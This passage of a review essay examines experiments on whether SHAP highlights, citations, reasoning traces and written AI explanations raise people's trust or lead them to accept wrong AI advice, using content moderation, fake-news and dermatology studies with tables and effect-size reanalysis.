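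The final drop isn't very surprising, since most people would lose confidence after a bad result, and the questions were hard. Six of the eight required choosing the right one of five ranges. Everyone who answered had already seen the SHAP values, so the study doesn't show how much the display taught people. It does show that the online group stayed confident while getting most of the questions wrong, and lost that confidence only when they saw their results. Moderators rarely get results like these. If trust follows the feeling of understanding, a SHAP display can raise moderators' trust even when they understand little, and their work will rarely show them the mistake.

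### Citations that few people check

Like an attribution score, a citation gives readers something to check, and its presence may reassure people who never check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

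In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the regression in the supplement gives little support for this. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 compared with none, and trust was 0.27 lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

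However, the regression result is hard to believe. Citations appeared as bare numerals, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one, which they did for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. For all the other answers, relevant and random citations looked identical, so the difference between them could not have affected trust. To produce the overall difference of 0.27, random citations would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by almost three points. Yet checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Trust also did not fall on later questions after someone had checked a random citation.

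Most of the difference probably came from who happened to be in each group. The regression treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. If the difference did come from who was in each group, the numerals raised trust regardless of what they linked to, as a trust cue would. But the same problem makes the rise in trust from having citations less certain.

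Checking seems to remove the trust that a random citation adds. When people had checked an answer's random citations, they trusted it no more than an answer without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = .38). Ding and colleagues also found that checking went with lower trust overall. But participants chose when to check, so suspicion may have caused the checking rather than the reverse. Checking an attribution score takes more effort than checking a citation, which only required moving a mouse. The moderator would have to delete "immigrants" and run the classifier again, and most screens don't offer a way to do that.

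### Highlighting the wrong words

If a display raised trust whatever it showed, random highlights would raise it as much as real ones. Papenmeier and colleagues tested this on a task much like the moderator's. They recruited 327 people to play the social media administrator of a company aimed at teenagers. Each person judged 15 tweets unaided, then saw the same tweets with labels from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The screen highlighted the four words that most influenced the classifier's label, four random words or no words.

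The researchers first checked that the real highlights were faithful. Given only the four highlighted words, the classifiers gave the same label as for the full tweet in 97 to 100% of cases, compared with 72 to 77% for four random words.

With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones didn't. With the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered trust, whereas a trust cue should raise it. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Faithful highlights also didn't lead people to trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong.

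This is good evidence that a display's content can affect trust, but it doesn't show that people recognized whether the display was faithful to the classifier. In an offensive tweet, the offending word is usually obvious. The average tweet had 14 or 15 words, so four random highlights would miss any particular word about 72% of the time. A participant could see that the insult wasn't highlighted without knowing anything about the classifier.

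Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found something similar with images in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. People underestimated a classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

Readers who respond to plausibility will sometimes trust a classifier less because its display is faithful. If the moderator's classifier reacts mainly to "immigrants", a faithful display may rightly lower trust, since that word is a poor reason for calling a post hateful. A false display that highlights "wreck" would avoid this loss of trust, so a company that chose its display by trust ratings could end up with the false one.

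### Explanations seen one at a time

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024, *Why Would You Suggest That?*) had 99 people imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to write headlines. The assistant responded in 11 styles. Some responses gave no reason for the headline, some explained it beforehand or afterward, and some gave a reason that the researchers had told the model to make up.

When people ranked responses side by side, they trusted those with explanations more and placed the false explanations lower. But when they rated each response separately, average trust was close to 4 out of 5 for every style, with no significant difference between styles (p = .60).

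The separate ratings count against both the cue account, which predicts that any explanation should earn more trust than none, and the idea that readers detect false explanations. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people trust whatever response they see in isolation, although the test could have missed small differences. They also couldn't confirm that the supposedly honest explanations were faithful to the model.

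One style of response openly tried to win trust by claiming that the assistant had thought deeply about the headline, but gave no reasons. It ranked below the responses with explanations, and participants said the claim made them trust the assistant less. A trust cue probably works best when readers don't recognize it as an attempt to win them over.

The difference between ranking and rating matters for the gains that Aziz and Truss and colleagues found, because their participants also saw versions both with and without the addition. A moderator normally sees only one version of the screen, so the gains might be smaller in actual moderation.

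Explanations may raise trust even when each person sees only one kind, as in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. People in that study judged 66.0% of the AI's answers correct when the answers came with supporting arguments, compared with 57.3% when they came alone. But each group had only 25 people, and the content of the arguments may have raised trust as well as their persuasive look.

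### Charts that look scientific

The evidence that people trust anything that looks scientific is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a trivial chart to a description of a drug made people believe more strongly that it worked, presumably because charts look scientific. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications and could not reproduce the finding. FORRT's online record of replications lists the outcome as a failure in its entry *Blinded with science*.

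There is also evidence against a similar claim, that a brain image makes a scientific argument more convincing. *The Replication Crisis*, a psychology textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, reports that Robert Michael and colleagues tried to show this effect with 197 people and found no hint of it.

Neither failure rules out the possibility that attribution displays raise trust whatever they show, since readers may take them, unlike a drug chart, as a direct view into the thing being explained. But the general claim isn't evidence about SHAP scores. Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, the web page for the drug replications, also describes a rival explanation that Dragicevic and Jansen investigated. A chart may strengthen people's belief in a drug by helping them judge how well it works. Coloured words could raise trust in the same way when the scores are accurate and the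 reader knows what the scores mean.

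## Whether attribution displays change decisions when the AI is wrong

A display that raises trust does little harm if it doesn't change people's decisions, but trust ratings don't measure decisions. In a survey from *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP scores with language-model text increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier. But they only rated statements about the reports, so the survey doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong classification.

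Ratings and decisions can even move in opposite directions. In an experiment by de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, 211 people played a game in which they chose whether to eat or avoid each of 12 mushrooms, with an AI recommending one or the other. Everyone played twice, once with an AI that was 96% accurate and once with one that was 60% accurate. One group also saw LIME scores for features such as odour and colour. On a trust scale from 0 to 7, this group's average was 4.98, compared with 4.50 for people who saw no explanation, and the scores raised trust in both AIs. The players' choices followed a different pattern:

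| Group | Recommendations followed, 96% AI | Recommendations followed, 60% AI |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84% | 84% |
| LIME scores | 93% | 75% |

Players who saw the scores gave the bad AI higher ratings but followed it less. This is encouraging for attribution displays, because the group without them followed both AIs equally often.

This result may not carry over to moderation. After every choice, players learned whether they had chosen well, feedback that moderators rarely see on their screens. The LIME display also showed how uncertain the AI was, and de Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that players responded to that uncertainty. The study didn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so players may also have rejected some correct advice from the bad AI.

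### Judgments before and after the advice

Agreement with an AI's advice is hard to interpret without a record of people's first judgments. In a thesis on predicting which COVID-19 patients need hospital care, Orlowska found that clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time when it came with explanations such as SHAP scores, though it had classified only half of the cases correctly. This may be over-reliance, but some clinicians could have reached the same wrong conclusion unaided. The thesis also compared three kinds of explanation with one another, but not with predictions shown without an explanation. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, an article on the same project, reports that only 10 clinicians took part.

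A good experiment should record people's first judgments, analyze right and wrong advice separately, and include two comparison groups. One group should see the AI's verdict without an explanation, so that the explanation's effect can be separated from the verdict's. The other should see no AI output, because people sometimes change their minds without advice.

Even then, the effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a display raises accuracy by $g$ points when the AI is right and lowers it by $l$ points when the AI is wrong, which happens in a share $w$ of cases:

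$$\text{net change} = (1-w)\,g - w\,l$$

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share $w$ of cases, and the display raises people's accuracy by $g$ when the AI is right and lowers it by $l$ when the AI is wrong. The display then raises overall accuracy if $w$ is below $g/(g+l)$. Two studies of the same display could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one included more AI errors.

### SHAP highlights on news items

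Yao's 2026 thesis at Leiden University used nearly all of these controls. Seventy people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw one of five interfaces and answered both questions again. The advice came from a fake-news classifier based on RoBERTa, and Yao chose the items so that it misclassified 10 of the 25.

The first interface showed no AI advice, and the second showed the classifier's verdict with its probability. The third also coloured words by their SHAP scores. The fourth revealed the colours three words at a time, starting with the highest scores. The fifth did the same and warned that the classifier might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events. Each participant saw five items with each interface, and Yao rotated the items so that each interface had 140 judgments on items the classifier got wrong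 and 210 on items it got right.

| Interface | Accuracy, first → final | Rise in confidence | Final answer agreed with wrong advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.3% → 73.4% | 2.2 | – | – |
| Verdict alone | 74.9% → 70.6% | 5.1 | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| All highlights at once | 75.4% → 70.0% | 8.1 | 61.4% | 32.9% |
| Gradual reveal | 74.0% → 73.1% | 10.3 | 58.6% | 22.1% |
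| Gradual reveal and warning | 73.4% → 71.7% | 4.6 | 52.1% | 27.1% |

When the AI was wrong, 85 of the 140 final answers agreed with it if people saw only the verdict, and 86 did if they also saw all the highlights. Seeing the highlights didn't help people reject wrong verdicts, but it didn't clearly mislead them further either.

The highlights could still have made readers somewhat more or less likely to end up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. In Yao's statistical model, the odds of this were 1.04 times as high with highlights as without, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.50. For a reader who would otherwise have an even chance of siding with the AI, that interval corresponds to a chance between 42% and 60%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Yao fitted the model with variational Bayes, a fast approximation that tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. A simple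 calculation from the counts gives an interval of about 0.64 to 1.67.

Final agreement also overstates the AI's influence. In the highlights condition, 86 final answers agreed with the AI when it was wrong, but 40 of them had been wrong from the start. People changed the other 46 from right to wrong, out of 100 answers that were right at first. This is still a strong effect, since people who saw no AI advice changed only 3.1% of their answers.

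People's accuracy fell because the classifier was right on only 60% of the items, while people were right on 74% without help. With highlights, their accuracy rose 12.9 points on items where the advice was right and fell 32.9 points where it was wrong, so the advice would lower overall accuracy if the classifier were wrong on more than 28% of items. If it had been wrong on 10% of similar items, its advice would probably have made people more accurate.

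Confidence rose by three points more with highlights than with the verdict alone, though Yao doesn't test this difference. People seem to have gained the extra confidence mostly in right answers. Yao also used a Brier score, which penalizes people for being confident and wrong, so lower is better. With highlights, it fell from 0.136 to 0.111 when the advice was right and barely changed when the advice was wrong (0.407 to 0.413).

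Yao recruited people through personal networks, student groups and online forums, and most were young and university-educated. On average, each person saw only two wrong verdicts with each interface. The median time on the screen was 4.0 seconds with all the highlights and 2.6 seconds with the verdict alone. Yao didn't check whether people noticed or understood the colours. Some of the items were also odd choices, such as a "true" item titled "What Is Stagflation, What Causes It, and Why Is It Bad?", which is a question and can't be true or fake.

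The highlights were also unlikely to help with this task. The classifier labeled as true a false item about changes to Canada's personal-data rules. SHAP can show which words led to that label, but not whether Canada changed its rules. A moderator can judge the highlights more easily because most of the evidence is in the post itself. If "immigrants" is deep red in a friendly post about a bakery, the moderator can see that the word is a poor basis for the classifier's decision.

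### Highlights in worked answers

Stronger evidence that highlights can mislead people comes from a different kind of display. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them, with matching colours for matching facts. The model generates these links itself, so they aren't attribution scores, but readers could easily take them for the same sort of evidence.

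In the study, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. They each checked 10 answers, with up to two minutes per answer. One group saw the answers with the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

With highlights, the average time per answer fell from 62 to 47 seconds. Students recognized 84.5% of the right answers, up from 78.8%, but caught only 54.8% of the wrong ones, down from 72.2%. Results varied widely within each group. If the reported spreads describe differences between students and the groups were about the same size, the improvement on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the decline on wrong answers probably isn't.

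Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's accuracy on a typical dataset, because language models are right more often than wrong. At face value, the benefit and harm of highlights cancel out when the model is wrong 25% of the time. But the estimate depends heavily on the benefit when the model is right, which is less certain than the harm when it is wrong.

Both groups read the same wording, so the only difference was the colours. Students may have taken the coloured links as a sign that an answer was well supported, or the links may have helped them follow the answer and stop checking sooner. No group saw coloured links in the wrong places, so the study can't separate the effect of having links from the effect of what they connected.

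The students could have found most of the errors by working through the answers, so anything that made them stop early would be harmful. Yao's participants had much less to work through, which may be why the highlights made so little difference.

### Heat maps and written explanations in skin diagnosis

Unlike these experiments, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared an attribution display with a written explanation. Its 623 participants, all members of the public, judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how the AI's advice changed participants' accuracy,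 in percentage points.

| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heat map had almost the same effect as the bare verdict, much like Yao's highlights. The written explanation helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people lost an estimated 4.8 points more with the text than with the verdict alone (interval 0.3 to 9.3). Text still gave the largest overall improvement because the AI was wrong only one time in six. By these estimates, the text would lose its advantage over the bare verdict if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time.

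The quality of the text mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists rated every explanation. When the AI was right, the text's advantage over the heat map was clearest among the explanations they had rated poorly. Nobody saw a heat map and a text together, so the study doesn't show whether a heat map would have made people more cautious about a bad text.

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to name the condition in photographs of a wider range of skin diseases. Wrong advice barely lowered their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. But the doctors had little accuracy to lose, because their first choice before seeing any advice was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who swapped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have counted as unaffected. The researchers' conclusion that the doctors could resist the AI's errors is therefore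 probably too generous.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers the August 2026 publication in *Nature Medicine*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the 2025 preprint, their accuracy improved 8.1 points more with the prediction alone than with the text, but the difference could be due to chance.

Students may be easier to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones didn't significantly raise it.

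### Reasoning traces and one-sided arguments

Language models now often show some of their reasoning before an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a May 2026 experiment, tested whether this helps people who can't check the answer themselves. High school graduates saw eight maths, physics or chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

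One of the five groups saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
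| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The table gives some support for this with the one-sided argument, but not with the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The paper calls the last column "false trust" and states that traces and one-sided arguments increased it, but it was lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

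When the AI's answer was wrong, presenting arguments for and against it worked best, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so the fall in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). The problems in the two sets of judgments may also have differed in other ways.

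In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants guessed whether each of 10 songs had come first or last, then saw the AI's predictions and could change their answers. Of the 40 people who also got bogus explanations, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only predictions. This difference of three people might not mean that bad explanations made participants less willing to follow the AI.

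A difference of three people is weak evidence, and both groups switched their answers in an average of 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The group with explanations had also guessed more accurately before seeing any AI output (70% against 63%), so they had less reason to change their answers. The study shows that a bogus explanation doesn't always persuade people, but it doesn't show that such an explanation protects them from bad advice.

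### Designs that make readers check

Some designers try to make people think harder about the advice. Judging such a design takes both of the rates from Schemmer's scheme, which follow from Yao's published counts:

| Interface | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 61% | 55% |
| All highlights at once | 59% | 54% |
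| Gradual reveal | 71% | 64% |
| Gradual reveal and warning | 51% | 62% |

Revealing the highlights a few at a time looks better than showing them all at once on both measures. But the odds of switching to wrong advice were 0.71 times as high, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.27, so the gradual reveal may have had no effect. It also took a median of 7.8 seconds per item instead of 4.0, which would add about 25 minutes for a moderator with 400 posts. Yao notes that the extra time or effort could explain any improvement, in which case a short delay might work just as well.

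In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked factual claims with a language model's help. They accepted 89% of its answers when its reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when the reasoning appeared after a delay, and 88% when they had to click a button to see it. Only about 23 people saw each format, so these differences could be due to chance.

In Yao's study, adding a warning about likely failures to the gradual reveal had no clear effect on agreement with wrong advice. After adjustment for people's first answers, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.61. Final agreement was 52.1% with the warning and 58.6% with the gradual reveal alone, but this gap already existed before people saw either interface. Without the warning, 53 of the 140 first answers happened to match the wrong AI, compared with 40 in the warning group.

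The warning may also have made people reject good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, people switched to the advice 51% of the time with the warning and 71% without it (odds ratio 0.35, interval 0.11 to 1.12). A general warning appears on every item, so it can't help people tell which advice to reject.

Sun and colleagues tested a warning about the particular answer, worded as the model's doubt about its own reasoning. This lowered acceptance from 91% to 84%, while a statement of confidence raised it to 96%. Neither statement was a reliable signal, because the researchers varied them independently of whether the reasoning was correct. They also put the errors in the reasoning, which didn't necessarily make the answer wrong. In their example, the model's answer that Miami isn't on the West Coast is correct even when its reasoning places Miami in California.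 If the other questions worked the same way, people who rejected an answer because of the warning rejected a correct one.

One option is to have the moderator choose a label before seeing the classifier's. Xu and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which people saw the AI's advice first and later reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same under both arrangements, among the public and among doctors.

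Showing the advice first may have affected deference more than accuracy. Xu and colleagues call people deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. When the advice came first, the share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher among the public, which could be due to chance, and 19 points higher among doctors who saw written explanations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias that affected even physicians. But the measure also includes people who ignored the AI and still got the hard cases wrong, and such people would be common among doctors who were right only 11.5% of the time.

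Making a first judgment can also leave people too reluctant to change their minds. Spillner and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiment, where people switched only 11% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI disagreed. Yao's participants also had to answer first, yet they switched to right advice about 60% of the time when they saw only the AI's verdict. So a first judgment doesn't always have this effect, and the difference may come from the task or from how good people thought the AI was.

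The moderator would also have to judge every post twice, and might dislike the system for it. Yao cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced over-reliance but received worse ratings.

**Opposing arguments.** Showing people arguments both for and against an answer, instead of a one-sided argument, lowered their acceptance of wrong answers from 58.0% to 46.9%, but also lowered their acceptance of right answers from 74.0% to 67.7%. Because half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, people judged more answers correctly overall. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge fewer correctly with both sides (66%) than with one-sided arguments (71%).

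A second argument would also give moderators more to read for every post. The platform could reduce this reading by showing the argument against a label only when the moderator's first judgment disagrees with the label, or when the classifier's probability is close to the cut-off. Under either rule, the moderator would not see that argument when the classifier is confidently wrong and the moderator makes the same mistake.

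Explanations can make corrupted data look normal. In the energy study, language-model judges became less likely to question bad forecasts after seeing explanations. A separate program could compare each input with the classifier's training data and flag anything unfamiliar, such as a new slang term or a mixture of languages, whether or not the explanation sounded sensible.

None of these experiments tested such a signal, so its effect on people's decisions is unknown. Its main drawback would probably be false alarms. If 20 of every 1,000 posts are unusual, and the program flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag 16 unusual posts and 49 ordinary ones. About three out of four flags would be false alarms, and a busy moderator might soon learn to ignore them. The classifier also doesn't necessarily get unusual posts wrong, and the signal would probably miss the bakery post, which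 is written in ordinary English.
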